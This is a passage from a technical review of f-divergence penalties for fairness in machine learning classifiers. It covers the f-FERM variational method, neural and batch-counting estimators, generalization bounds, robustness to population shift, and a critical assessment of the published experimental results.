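| TV | a | −½ to ½ | ½ if t > 1, −½ if t < 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | a/(1 − a) | below 1 | 1 − 1/√t |
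| Jensen-Shannon | −ln(2 − e^a) | below ln 2 | ln(2t/(1 + t)) |

Baharlouei and colleagues write −1/a − 2 for squared Hellinger because they start from f(t) = 2(1 − √t). This function gives the same divergence, but its best a is lower by 1.

The variational form removes the bias only if its variables carry over from one batch to the next. For example, the squared gap g² equals the maximum over a of a·g − a²/4, reached at a = 2g. At exact parity the best a is 0, and with a held there, a batch that happens to show a gap of 0.25 adds nothing to the penalty. If the algorithm chose the best a separately for each batch, the penalty would be that batch's squared gap, which averages 0.0625. It must therefore update a by a small step on each batch, a ← a + s(g − a/2), where g is the gap in the current batch and s is the step size. The variable a is then a running average of twice the gap, so chance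 differences between batches largely cancel.

### One variable for each outcome and group

In f-FERM, Baharlouei and colleagues apply this form to their comparison of each group with the whole population. The method needs one variable A_jk for each outcome j and group k, so a yes/no model with eight groups needs 16. Let F_j be the model's probability of outcome j for a person and π_k the share of people in group k. A person in group k then adds to the training objective their own loss plus λ times

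Σ_j F_j · (A_jk − Σ_m π_m f*(A_jm)),

where m runs over all the groups. The objective is the average of these contributions, so its gradient on a random mini-batch is unbiased, even for a batch of one person. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Count the group shares π_k once, over the whole training set.
2. Draw a mini-batch and compute the model's probabilities for the people in it.
3. Keep A fixed and move the model's parameters a small step that reduces the loss plus penalty.
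4. Keep the model fixed and move A a small step that increases the penalty.
5. Return to step 2.

The expression in brackets above acts as a penalty on each outcome. Suppose the lender has equal numbers of men and women, approves them at rates of 0.50 and 0.40 respectively, and uses the chi-squared divergence.

| | A for "approve" | A for "reject" | Charge for "approve" | Charge for "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
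| Men | 0.222 | −0.182 | 0.210 | −0.190 |
| Women | −0.222 | 0.182 | −0.235 | 0.174 |

Raising a man's approval probability by 0.01 adds 0.0040λ to his part of the objective, and raising a woman's by 0.01 subtracts 0.0041λ from hers. The penalty therefore discourages approving men and encourages approving women. As the approval rates converge, step 4 moves every A towards its value at parity, where both effects vanish. The effect on each person depends on their group but not on who else is in the batch, whereas a plug-in penalty changes with the other people drawn.

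The objective is concave in A but generally not convex in the model's parameters, so f-FERM is guaranteed to reach only an approximately stationary point, where the average size of the gradient is at most some small ε. This point may not be the best model, and with a fixed λ it can have any level of divergence. For batches of one person, Baharlouei and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed grows no faster than 1/ε⁸, or 1/ε⁵ for chi-squared. For chi-squared, Lowy and colleagues show that using larger batches, of a size proportional to 1/ε², reduces the total number of gradient evaluations to the order of 1/ε⁴. These are worst-case limits, so training may take less computation.

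Both proofs assume that every outcome keeps a positive overall probability throughout training. The condition matters because the objective's curvature in A_jk is proportional to π_k times the overall probability of outcome j. For chi-squared, this curvature also sets how fast A_jk approaches its best value. For a group that makes up half the population and an outcome with a probability of 0.45, the product is 0.225. For a group of 1% and an outcome with a probability of 0.02, it is 0.0002, so A_jk adapts about a thousand times more slowly. Until A_jk gets close to its best value, the penalty understates the disparity affecting that group.

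The proof of Baharlouei and colleagues needs A to stay bounded. They argue that positive overall probabilities ensure this, which holds for chi-squared and TV but not for KL, reverse KL, squared Hellinger or Jensen-Shannon. The best A depends on the ratio t between a group's rate for an outcome and the overall rate. If the lender approves many people but almost nobody from one group, t is close to zero for that group. As t approaches zero, the best A tends to minus infinity for these four divergences, so they also need each outcome's probability to stay well above zero within every group.

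The published algorithm does not enforce the limits on A, which must stay below 0 for reverse KL and below ln 2 for Jensen-Shannon, so that is left to the person writing the code. Lowy and colleagues, whose earlier method treats chi-squared in a similar way, keep their variables inside a fixed range to satisfy their proof, though they got good results without doing so.

The step sizes in the experiments also differ from those in the theorem. In the theorem, the model's step size shrinks like ε⁴ and A's like ε², so that A can keep up with a slowly changing model. In their experiments, Baharlouei and colleagues gave A the smaller step, 0.000001 compared with 0.00001 for the model. The theorem's unknown constants might allow this, but the proof does not directly cover those runs. The researchers also trained each model without a penalty for the first 300 of 2,000 passes through the data.

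Each step of f-FERM takes little more computation than a step of ordinary training, and the main extra work is tuning the step size for A. The method's main limitation is that it needs a finite set of outcomes. For a continuous prediction, such as an insurance premium, A becomes a function with infinitely many values. Baharlouei and colleagues call this case intractable without an approximation, such as sorting predictions into bands.

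### A small network in place of the variables

Zhong and Tandon replace the list of variables with a small neural network T, which takes the classifier's output and returns a number. For two groups i and j, the network learns to maximise

average of T(x) over group i − average of f*(T(x)) over group j,

where x is the classifier's output. The classifier then learns to minimise its loss plus λ times this value. Because T accepts any number as input, the method can compare whole score distributions without bands.

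The estimate is only a lower bound on the divergence, because the variational form takes the maximum over all functions and a network of a given size can represent only some of them. If T could only be a straight line, for example, the largest possible value for chi-squared would be the squared gap in averages divided by group j's variance. In the earlier hiring example, where the groups have equal averages but different outcomes, this estimate would be 0 while the true chi-squared is 1. The classifier could then satisfy the penalty without removing the disparity.

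Zhong and Tandon's network, which has two hidden layers of five units each, or three layers for face images, is more flexible than a line, but its design still affects how much fairness it enforces. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the parity gap was 0.126 without a penalty. At the highest penalty weight, the gap fell to 0.018 when the estimator used sigmoid units but only to 0.108 when it used ReLU units. A developer who looked only at the estimated divergence could conclude that the classifier was fair when the estimator was too weak to detect the unfairness.

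The estimate can also be too high if the network trains for many steps on the same people, because it begins to fit chance differences between them and the bias of small batches returns. Zhong and Tandon used batches of 2,048 people, or 256 for face images, which limits this problem. With 1,024 people per group and evenly spread scores, chance alone produces an apparent gap of about 0.01. This may explain why a simple plug-in penalty did about as well as the network in their comparison.

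The network also makes training slower. On COMPAS, the estimator took 100 steps per classifier step. With four groups, the same setting would need 600 estimator steps per classifier step, 100 for each of the six pairs of groups. The face-image experiments used three, which takes less computation but gives the estimator fewer updates to adapt to the changing classifier. The paper gives no proof that this alternating training converges.

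### Counting within each batch

Monnier and colleagues estimate mutual information without a maximization step. Their method, MIFair, estimates the joint distribution of group and outcome by averaging the model's probabilities over the people in a mini-batch, then puts the result directly into the formula for mutual information. They avoid variational and adversarial estimators, citing extra computation, instability, and the risk that a lower bound underestimates the dependence.

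Their objection to lower bounds applies more to Zhong and Tandon than to f-FERM, whose table of variables can represent the exact divergence for a finite list of outcomes. The table can still understate the divergence when its values lag during training. Counting instead overstates the dependence. If prediction and group are independent, the mutual information between yes/no decisions and K groups, computed from n people, averages about (K − 1)/(2n). With eight groups and 256 people, this is 0.014, nearly three times the 0.005 that results from the lender's ten-point gap between two equal groups. MIFair uses probabilities instead of decisions, which cuts the figure to about 0.005 if the scores are evenly spread, but a perfectly fair model would still look about as unfair as that lender.

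Monnier and colleagues therefore ask for large batches with enough people from every group, which is hard when groups are small. A group that makes up 1% of the data is missing from more than half of all random batches of 64, and it gets no correction in those batches. When a batch contains exactly one member of the group, that person's probability stands for the whole group, and the penalty pulls it towards the batch average even if the person's application is strong. The shortage is worse for equal opportunity, where Monnier and colleagues found their method somewhat weaker.

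For a model with two or three large groups and batches of several hundred people, counting is probably the best method to try first. It adds no second optimisation or extra step size, and takes only a few lines of code. Its bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size, so a developer can check for it by doubling the batch and seeing whether the results change.

Kernel density estimates can detect a gap between decisions that averaging probabilities misses. They replace each person's score with a narrow bell curve centred on it. A group's estimated approval rate is the average share of each curve that lies above the threshold. This estimate changes smoothly as scores move. In the earlier case, everyone in group A scores 0.55, while half of group B scores 0.95 and half 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, curves with a standard deviation of 0.1 give approval rates of 69% and 50%. The estimated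 gap of 0.19 is closer to the true 0.50 than the gap of 0 between the averages. A standard deviation of 0.02 gives an estimate of 0.49, but then only people very close to the threshold affect the gradient.

Zhong and Tandon argue that kernel density estimates do not scale to data with many dimensions. This objection matters mainly for internal representations and models with many outcomes, since a single score has only one dimension. With small batches, bias in the gradients is the greater concern. Lowy and colleagues list an existing kernel density method among those with biased mini-batch gradients and no proof of convergence.

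### Enforcing a limit with the variational form

f-FERM, Zhong and Tandon's method and MIFair all fix λ in advance, so none of them enforces a stated limit on the divergence. A developer can add one by putting the variational form inside the Lagrangian. Training then minimises over the model and maximises over both A and λ. For f-FERM's table of variables, each mini-batch gives an unbiased estimate of the variational sum at the current A, so chance differences between batches no longer push λ upwards.

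The remaining error is an underestimate. While A lags behind its best values, the sum is below the true divergence, so λ stays too low and the model can exceed the limit without the training log showing it. The developer can detect this by periodically computing the plug-in divergence over the whole training set, for example after each pass through the data. This takes little compute compared with training because it needs the model's predictions but no gradients.

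## Does a constraint met in training hold for new people?

A model can keep the divergence between groups' predictions within a limit on its training data but exceed that limit on new people. The training sample may be too small to represent the population it came from, or the new people may come from a different population, as when a bank trains a model on applicants in one state and lends in another. More data from the original population helps only with the first problem.

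### Small samples and flattering errors

Suppose a lender tests a finished model on 100 men and 100 women. If the model's true approval rate is 0.5 for both groups, the measured gap between their approval rates has a standard error of 0.07, so a gap of seven percentage points would not be unusual. With 10,000 people in each group, the standard error is 0.007.

Choosing a model by its measured gap adds to the problem. Suppose the lender has 20 models, each with a true gap of 0.07, and tests each on 100 men and 100 women. If the approval rates are near one half and the errors are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one model has a measured gap of zero, and the lender will pick that one. Training under a fairness constraint searches a far larger set of models in the same way.

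### A bound for every f-divergence

Fukuchi and Sakuma limit the true divergence using quantities estimated from the sample. They compare the joint distribution of group and prediction with the product of the marginals, so they need the ratio of the product to the joint probability for each person. Weighting people by these ratios makes group and prediction independent. If the lender approves 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the weights are 0.9 for an approved man, 1.1 for a rejected man, 1.125 for an approved woman and 0.917 for a rejected woman. Each group then has 450 weighted approvals. Averaging f over everyone's weight gives the divergence, which for chi-squared is 0.0101.

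The method finds the weights by comparing two sets of averages, or moments, of many test functions of group and prediction. It computes the first set from each person's own group and prediction, with the weights applied. For the second, it pairs one person's group with another person's prediction, which removes any dependence between group and prediction. It picks the weights that minimize the largest mismatch between the two sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy.

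Training then minimises the loss subject to

estimated divergence + a · mismatch ≤ η,

where the constant a must be large enough for the test functions to capture the slope of f. For a given classifier, the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

true divergence ≤ estimated divergence + a · mismatch + c · √(2 ln(1/ρ)/n),

where n is the number of people. The last term shrinks as 1/√n for every f, but c depends on f and on how far the true ratios can be from 1. In the table, TV has the usual factor of one half. The last column gives the sample size at which the error term, at 95% confidence and with ratios between 1/2 and 2, falls to the lender's own divergence.

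| Divergence | c, ratios from 1/2 to 2 | c, ratios from 1/10 to 10 | Lender's value | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 3.5 | 15.5 | 0.050 | 29,000 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2.1 | 21 | 0.0025 | 3.9 million |
| KL | 4.1 | 41 | 0.0051 | 4.0 million |
| Chi-squared | 9.3 | 225 | 0.0101 | 5.0 million |

Fukuchi and Sakuma conclude that Hellinger has the smallest constant. This is partly a matter of scale, because squared Hellinger also gives the smallest value for the same disparity. Their definition of TV omits the factor of one half, which doubles its constant. With that factor included, TV has a smaller constant than Hellinger when the ratios can range from 1/10 to 10.

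TV has a larger advantage for bounding the parity gap. Near parity, the smooth divergences shrink with the square of the gap, but the error term does not. Halving the smallest gap that the bound can rule out therefore takes four times as many people with TV and sixteen times as many with the smooth divergences. But the bound is a worst case, and the actual error can be much smaller. For a fixed classifier at parity, with two groups and 10,000 people, the estimated mutual information is only about 0.00005 too high on average.

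The bound also assumes that the true ratios stay between two positive limits. The ratio for a group and an outcome is the overall rate of that outcome divided by the group's rate. It can't fall below the group's share of the population, because the group's own members count towards the overall rate, but it has no upper limit. If the lender approves 40% of all applicants and 4% of one group, the ratio for approvals in that group is 10. If it approves nobody in the group, the assumption fails. When an outcome is rare, its absence from a sample doesn't show that the group's true rate is zero. With a true approval rate of 1%, a sample of 30 women contains no approvals 74% of the time.

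The proof covers a classifier chosen before the sample is drawn. Fukuchi and Sakuma apply it to a classifier that training selects using that same sample, which requires a further step. With N candidate classifiers, for example, the developer must replace ρ with ρ/N, but a neural network has no such short list. Their convex program for linear classifiers is also flawed. With two outcomes, the printed constraints require the score for "approve" to exceed the score for "reject" by at least γ, and the score for "reject" to exceed the score for "approve" by at least 1 − γ. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 1, which is impossible. The paper contains no experiments that would have exposed this contradiction.

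### Fairness overfitting

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, tested whether fairness measured on the training data holds for new people. They trained neural networks with and without fairness penalties on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. With every method, the gap between groups was larger for new people than on the training data, especially when data were scarce. Compared with ordinary training, some penalties slightly reduced this difference, while others increased it, in some cases doubling it.

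They bound the expected difference between the two gaps. Zamani and colleagues proved a similar bound, and for two groups with shares p₀ and p₁ both come to roughly

(1/p₀ + 1/p₁) · √(κ/(2n)).

Here κ is the mutual information between the trained model and the training people's features and groups, so it measures how much the model depends on which people were sampled. Zamani and colleagues add ln 2 to κ because they bound errors in both directions. They also compare the training gap with the gap in the population. Laakom and colleagues instead compare it with the average gap in new samples of the same size, which is positive even for a perfectly fair model.

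If a developer uses the sample only to choose among 20 models trained on other data, κ is at most ln 20, or about 3.0. With 10,000 people split into two equal groups, the bound of Zamani and colleagues is 0.054. If one group makes up 10% of the sample, the bound rises to 0.15. If it makes up 1%, the bound is 1.4, which is too large to guarantee anything.

The last figure exaggerates the problem. A 1% group has 100 members in this sample, and the standard error of their approval rate is at most 0.05. For a fixed model, the total sample size needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the small group's share. The bounds give 1/p² because their proofs use the largest possible effect of one person instead of the variance.

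For equalized odds, the bound of Laakom and colleagues depends on the number of people in the smallest combination of group and label. If 500 of 1,000 people are women and 11% of those women have a high income, the smallest combination is the 55 high-income women. For the same κ, the bound is then about nine times as large as for demographic parity.

The method extends to TV with any number of outcomes, because changing one person's prediction moves TV by at most one divided by the size of that person's group. The same argument fails for KL and chi-squared. For example, if a lender has approved some men and none of 30 women, approving one woman changes KL(men||women) from infinite to finite.

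For a neural network, κ can be too large for the formula to be useful and is hard to estimate. Laakom and colleagues therefore also put people in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which member of each pair to train on. Their bound then depends on how much one can learn about the coin tosses from the model's measured unfairness. On COMPAS, the bound closely followed the observed differences, but each point on their graphs took 1,050 runs, which is too many for routine use.

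Since their bound is smallest for groups of equal size, they tried filling half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 training people and gender as the attribute, the gap on new people changed as follows:

| Penalty | Ordinary batches | Balanced batches |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in average scores | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice remover (mutual information) | 0.136 | 0.126 |

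These results are useful, but they only weakly support the theory. The bound uses the group sizes in the whole training set, which balanced batches don't change. Balanced batches only show the network members of the smaller group more often, so the improvement may come from a less noisy estimate of the gap at each step. Overfitting does not explain the prejudice remover's large gap, which was about the same with 250 training people (0.128) as with 2,500. At the weight used, the penalty probably did too little to close it.

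### Carrying a mutual-information limit to the population

Zamani and colleagues also prove that a limit on the mutual information between prediction and group in the sample also holds approximately in the population, with an error that depends on κ, n and the number of combinations of outcome and group. For yes/no decisions, two groups, 10,000 people and a choice between 20 models, the theorem allows an error of 0.40. The lender's ten-point gap corresponds to a mutual information of only 0.005, and reducing the allowed error to that level would take about 270 million people. The allowed error vanishes as the sample grows, but at realistic sample sizes it is too large for the theorem to certify a model.

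This error has no 1/p term, so a rare group doesn't make it worse. That is hardly an advantage, because mutual information is barely affected by what happens to a rare group. The number of combinations of score band and group matters more. With ten score bands and eight groups there are 80, and the theorem gives no guarantee for 10,000 people.

If a developer checks each group's approval rate on the same data after every training run and uses the results to plan the next run, each check adds to κ. Zamani and colleagues count saved models, choices of settings and decisions to stop training in the same way. They also warn that a model that contains little information about the training people's groups can still overfit its parity score by memorising their other features. The simplest protection is a sample that is not used for training or selection, for which κ is zero.

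Even a separate sample may be too small if there are many groups. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) prove that any reliable test of the largest gap between a group and the average needs a number of people at least proportional to the number of groups, and ten yes/no attributes already define 1,024 groups. They propose a relaxed measure that allows some slack on a small share of the groups. Testing it requires a number of people that grows only with the square root of the number of groups. If the developer can choose how many people to sample from each group, the number required doesn't depend on the number of groups, but it grows as the fourth power of 1/ε, where ε is the gap to detect. The relaxed measure is never larger than the true largest gap, so it can miss a disparity confined to one small group.

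### When the population changes

All these bounds assume that new people come from the same source as the training data. Baharlouei and colleagues drop this assumption in two robust versions of f-FERM, which penalise the largest divergence possible if the observed probabilities were wrong by up to δ.

For the lender with equal numbers of men and women, the probabilities are 0.25 for approved men, 0.25 for rejected men, 0.20 for approved women and 0.30 for rejected women. If each can move by 0.01, the approval rates can become 52% for men and 38% for women, which widens the gap from 10 to 14 percentage points. The developer can use this method without knowing why the probabilities changed, but has to guess how much they might change.

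The version for small shifts, called f-DRO, replaces the worst case with a first-order approximation. It computes how steeply the divergence rises as each probability changes, then adds δ times the combined steepness to the divergence. For the lender, chi-squared is 0.0101 and a δ of 0.01 adds 0.0162, for a total of 0.0263. This total contains two errors that partly offset each other. The approximation is too low if the joint distribution and the product of its marginals can move separately, because the exact worst case is then 0.0328. But the two can't move separately, and the 14-point gap has a chi-squared of only 0.0198. The objective printed in the paper contains the added terms but omits the divergence itself, which a first-order approximation should include. Each training step needs predictions for the whole training set but gradients only for a mini-batch.

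The version for large shifts, f-infinity, uses KL and lets every probability move by up to δ in either direction. It adds δ to every joint probability, subtracts δ from every product of marginals, and computes the divergence between the results, which no longer sum to 1. For the lender, the penalty at δ = 0.01 is 0.088, compared with 0.083 at exact parity. That 0.005 difference is about the same as with ordinary KL, so the method hardly changes the pressure on common outcomes. It adds pressure where a product of marginals is close to δ. If one group makes up 1% of the population and the overall approval rate is 45%, the product is 0.0045. Subtracting 0.01 leaves zero, and the penalty is infinite whatever the model does, so the developer has to keep δ below the smallest product.

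For KL, adding δ gives the worst case only if a group's rate for an outcome is more than about 37% of the overall rate. Below that, KL rises as the group's rate falls, so subtracting δ gives the worst case. Baharlouei and colleagues state that KL meets the conditions for adding δ, but the formula understates the worst case for the groups that a model excludes most.

### Flipped labels and fifty states

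In their first experiment, Baharlouei and colleagues changed the recorded gender of up to 20% of the people in the Adult census income dataset. They trained models to reach 80% accuracy on the test data and compared the parity gaps. Both robust versions, f-DRO and f-infinity, had smaller gaps than the competing methods, and f-DRO did better than f-infinity. The KL and chi-squared divergences gave similar results.

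This experiment tests errors in one column of the data more than a change of population. With groups of equal size and random errors at a rate e, the measured gap is 1 − 2e times the true one, so at a 20% error rate a true gap of 0.10 appears as 0.06. A developer who knows the error rate can correct for this by tightening the limit, without a robust method. The experiment doesn't include errors that depend on a person's income or prediction, which would be harder to handle.

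The second experiment is closer to a bank's situation. Baharlouei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models adjusted to be fair on income data from one US state were not fair in another. They trained models on newer census data from California or Texas, with a training gap of 0.02, and tested them in all 50 states. f-infinity kept the gap smaller than the other methods did, while f-DRO was more accurate. They recommend f-infinity when fairness has priority and f-DRO for a better balance between fairness and accuracy.

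The graph shows the average over the states and the 25th to 75th percentile range. That range leaves out about 12 states at each end, including those where the constraint failed worst, which matter most to a lender entering a single state. The methods started from the same training gap but ended with different accuracies, so part of f-infinity's advantage may come from being stricter. Because demographic parity needs no labels, a lender can check it on its first applicants in the new state.

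### Certifying fairness under a shift

The robust versions of f-FERM change training but don't certify how unfair the finished model could become. Certification starts from a finished model and bounds the harm from any shift up to a given size. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses an f-divergence to measure the shift instead of the unfairness. It bounds a model's loss on any population that lies within a chosen Hellinger distance of the training data and has the same share of positive labels in every group. The bound was tight when only the proportions of groups and labels changed, and looser when people's features could change too. If no population with equal shares lies within the chosen distance, the method gives no certificate.

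In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) argue against using f-divergences to measure the shift between populations. A KL limit around a sample, for example, allows only reweighting the people already in it, so it rules out an applicant whose income nobody in the sample had. The paper instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's features would have to move to turn one population into the other.

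In the simplest case, nobody's features can move by more than δ, so only people within δ of the model's decision boundary can get a different decision. Suppose the lender approves 50% of men and 40% of women, 3% of all men are rejected but within δ of approval, and 2% of all women are approved but within δ of rejection. The worst-case gap is 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.15. If the limit applies to the average movement instead, a small group's approval rate can change more than a large group's, because moving all the small group's members adds little to the average.

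Ehyaei and colleagues also account for having only a sample. If the sample is large enough, the worst-case gap computed around it is, with high probability, at least as large as the true gap. It is also no larger than the population's worst case for a slightly bigger shift, and the extra shift shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the sample size. In 10,000 trials on home equity credit applications, they drew 1,000 people each time, trained a classifier and computed its worst-case gap, which usually exceeded the gap in the full data. To compute the worst case, they calculate how far each person is from the decision boundary and sort people by how much moving them would widen the gap. This is fast enough for an audit.

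The certificate assumes that the recorded groups and labels are correct and that their proportions stay the same. It therefore doesn't cover the flipped gender labels or a move to a state where a different share of women have high incomes.

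## What have the experiments found?

In experiments, an f-divergence penalty consistently narrows the gap between groups and usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Results are less consistent on whether it does this better than other penalties, and on which divergence works best. Zhong and Tandon reported gains of up to 13% over rival methods and found chi-squared the best choice for demographic parity on every real dataset they tried. Baharlouei and colleagues found hardly any difference between divergences when there were two groups, and no single best one when there were four.

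### Turning a trade-off into one number

Varying the penalty weight λ gives each method a curve of accuracy against the fairness gap. These curves are hard to rank when they cross, so Zhong and Tandon compare the areas under them. They call a pair of gap and accuracy values achievable if some classifier has at most that gap and at least that accuracy. They join the results of different runs with straight lines, because choosing between two models at random can reach the points in between. A larger area means higher accuracy on average over the same range of gaps.

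The area under the whole curve hides most of the differences between methods. On Adult, the census income dataset, Zhong and Tandon's network without a penalty had an accuracy of 0.843 and a parity gap of 0.087 between white people and everyone else. Any method can fall back on this model when the allowed gap is above 0.087, so all the curves coincide over 91% of the axis. They therefore also report a "low-bias" area, which covers only gaps smaller than that of the model without a penalty. Their numbers are consistent with dividing this area by the width of the range, which would make it the average accuracy there.

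The two areas are therefore not independent evidence. On Adult, a rival method with a low-bias area of 0.78 should have a whole-curve area of about 0.913 × 0.843 + 0.087 × 0.78 = 0.84. Raising the low-bias area to 0.88 raises the whole-curve area only to 0.85. Zhong and Tandon report these values, so the 0.10 lead in low-bias area and the 0.01 lead in whole-curve area reflect the same result.

### Zhong and Tandon's results

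They used four real datasets:

- COMPAS: 7,214 criminal defendants, with a model that predicts who will reoffend within two years.
- Adult: 45,222 people, with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year.
- Law School: 4,862 students, with a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam.
- CelebA: 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with a model that predicts which faces carry the label "attractive".

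The groups were white and non-white people in the first three datasets and men and women in CelebA. A fifth, synthetic dataset had 15,000 points in two interleaving half circles, with positive rates of about 35% and 65% in the two groups.

The comparison methods included four other penalties, based on a kernel density estimate, a correlation coefficient, a covariance and the difference between groups' error rates. Zhong and Tandon also tested a method that transforms the data before training and, for equalized odds, the method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts a trained model's decisions. The table shows the results for demographic parity, with standard deviations over the five runs at each penalty weight.

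| Dataset | Low-bias area, best f-divergence | Low-bias area, best rival | Whole curve, best f-divergence | Whole curve, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.883 ± 0.026 | 0.782 ± 0.013 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Law School | 0.701 ± 0.003 | 0.667 ± 0.032 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| COMPAS | 0.650 ± 0.021 | 0.636 ± 0.037 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | 0.712 ± 0.022 | 0.699 ± 0.048 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic | 0.884 ± 0.021 | 0.895 ± 0.003 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

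The leads on COMPAS and CelebA are smaller than the spread between runs, and the lead on Law School is about as large as the competing method's standard deviation. On the synthetic data, the kernel density penalty is ahead. The lead is large only on Adult, and there is a problem with that figure.

Zhong and Tandon define their accuracy curve so that an accuracy achievable at a gap of 0.05 is also achievable at every larger gap. The curve therefore never falls, and its average over the low-bias range can't exceed its average over the whole range. On Adult, however, the reported low-bias average is higher than the full-range average, at 0.88 against 0.85 for demographic parity and 0.90 against 0.85 for equalized odds. Both low-bias averages are also well above the 0.843 accuracy of the model without a penalty. Every other entry in the main tables, which cover two groups, is consistent with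 the definition. The paper's headline gains of 13% and 10% come from these two low-bias averages. If the low-bias average can't exceed 0.843, the lead for demographic parity is at most 0.06, or 8%.

The five rival methods scored suspiciously low on Adult, between 0.72 and 0.78. About three quarters of the people in the dataset have low incomes, so a model that predicts a low income for everybody is 75% accurate and has no parity gap. Choosing at random between this model and the one without a penalty gives a straight line from an accuracy of 0.75 at a gap of zero to 0.843 at a gap of 0.087. The average along this line is 0.80, which is higher than any of the rivals' scores. This is probably because the sweeps for the rivals produced few good models close to parity. Baharlouei and colleagues plot a similar random baseline alongside their own results, which makes such failures visible.

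For equalized odds, the clearest improvement was on CelebA, where squared Hellinger reached a low-bias area of 0.676 ± 0.012, against 0.640 ± 0.007 for the best competing method. The leads on COMPAS, Law School and the synthetic data were all below 0.01. It is unclear which penalty produced these results. Zhong and Tandon's preprint gives a formula that uses only people with the positive label, while the version in the conference proceedings gives one that conditions on each label. Both versions report the same gains, so at most one of the formulas describes the experiments.

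With race and gender combined into four groups, chi-squared no longer led the covariance penalty on Adult. Its low-bias area was 0.807 ± 0.023, compared with 0.809 ± 0.076 for the covariance penalty. Chi-squared was ahead by 0.014 on both COMPAS and Law School, but those differences were also within the spread.

Zhong and Tandon also checked how well each model still ranked people within a group. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen person with the positive label scores higher than one with the negative label, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For white people, the strongest demographic-parity penalty lowered this probability from 0.90 to 0.88 on Adult and from 0.81 to 0.80 on Law School. Three rival penalties reduced it to between 0.53 and 0.56 for white law students. But a weight of 9 has a different effect with each penalty, and the comparison doesn't include the parity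 gaps that remained, so the rival penalties may have been weighted far too heavily.

The f-divergence penalty sometimes reduced accuracy more. On COMPAS, the largest penalty weight nearly closed the parity gap but lowered accuracy from 0.68 to 0.61.

### Did they pick the best divergence afterwards?

Zhong and Tandon tested KL, squared Hellinger and chi-squared, each with three estimators: their small neural network, the plug-in estimate, and a method that estimates the ratio of the two groups' probabilities and averages f over it. This makes nine versions for each dataset and fairness criterion. According to its caption, their main table compares "our best results" with the rivals, and the scores come from test data. For the three tabular datasets, the training and test sets add up to the whole dataset, which leaves no separate validation data, so they appear to have chosen the best versions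 using the test results.

Picking the best of the nine versions after seeing the results inflates its score. If the versions were equally good and their errors independent, the best would beat the average by about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.014 on both COMPAS and CelebA. The leads there were 0.014 and 0.013, so selection alone could account for them. The errors are probably correlated, however, which would make the effect smaller.

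On the Law School dataset, the paper's proposed neural estimator had an area under the whole curve of 0.71 with all three divergences, and the best rival method had 0.72. The chi-squared divergence with the plug-in estimate had the highest area, 0.73. Across all 30 combinations of dataset, divergence and criterion, the neural estimator did better than the plug-in estimate in 10, worse in 6 and equally well in 14.

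A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the divergence on validation data and using the test data once. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) used a stricter design. It fixed its 21 datasets before training any fairness method, ran every method with 11 seeds, and compared the methods at three levels of disparity on validation data. The benchmark covers numerical predictions and uses ordinary numeric columns as stand-ins for sensitive attributes, so its results can't show which f-divergence is best for lending or hiring.

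Experiments could compare penalties with the optimal fair classifier as well as with rival methods. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the most accurate classifier under a parity limit for any number of outcomes. They note that theory seldom shows that penalties and other training-time methods reach this optimum. With synthetic data, where the true probabilities are known, an experiment could use their result to measure how far each penalty falls short.

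### f-FERM and small batches

Baharlouei and colleagues mainly tested f-FERM on the Adult dataset, with gender and race combined into four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men), and measured unfairness by the parity gap. With one attribute and two groups, or with larger batches, the curves for different divergences were so close that the paper omits them. With four groups and batches of eight, the divergences gave clearly different results, except at small parity gaps, where the curves converged.

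KL stood out at small weights, where it improved both accuracy and fairness. As the earlier argument about sweeps shows, a penalty cannot reduce the training loss if training finds the exact minimum, so the improvement must come from something else, such as better performance on new data, the difference between the loss and accuracy, or noise in training. Baharlouei and colleagues concluded that no divergence was best throughout and recommended choosing one by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data to compare the candidates.

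f-FERM with reverse KL performed consistently across batches of 64, 8 and 2 people and on the full dataset. Three rival methods, based on correlations and a kernel density estimate, became much worse as batches shrank. This fits the theory, because a penalty that estimates the dependence inside each batch is badly biased when the batch is small. A batch of two people, for example, can include at most two of the four groups.

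The size of the advantage is harder to judge. Baharlouei and colleagues present these results only as graphs, and they left five other methods off the graph because those did worse. A batch size of 2 also takes 32 times as many training steps as a batch size of 64 for the same number of passes through the data, so a fair comparison would need a different step size for each competing method at each batch size. The result matters most for large models on limited hardware, since a developer training a small network on a table of applicants can easily use batches of several hundred.

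f-FERM also beat three other methods in two smaller experiments with batches of 64, one on COMPAS with equal opportunity as the fairness criterion and one on German Credit with equalized odds.

### Why do the papers disagree about the best divergence?

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Zhong and Tandon also say that the best divergence depends on the dataset and the fairness criterion, and their claim for chi-squared rests on small margins. Over the whole curve, chi-squared tied with both other divergences on COMPAS and with squared Hellinger on Adult, and it led by 0.01 on Law School and CelebA. For equalized odds, Zhong and Tandon name squared Hellinger as the winner on COMPAS and Law School in their text, but in their table it wins on Law School and CelebA, and chi-squared wins on COMPAS.

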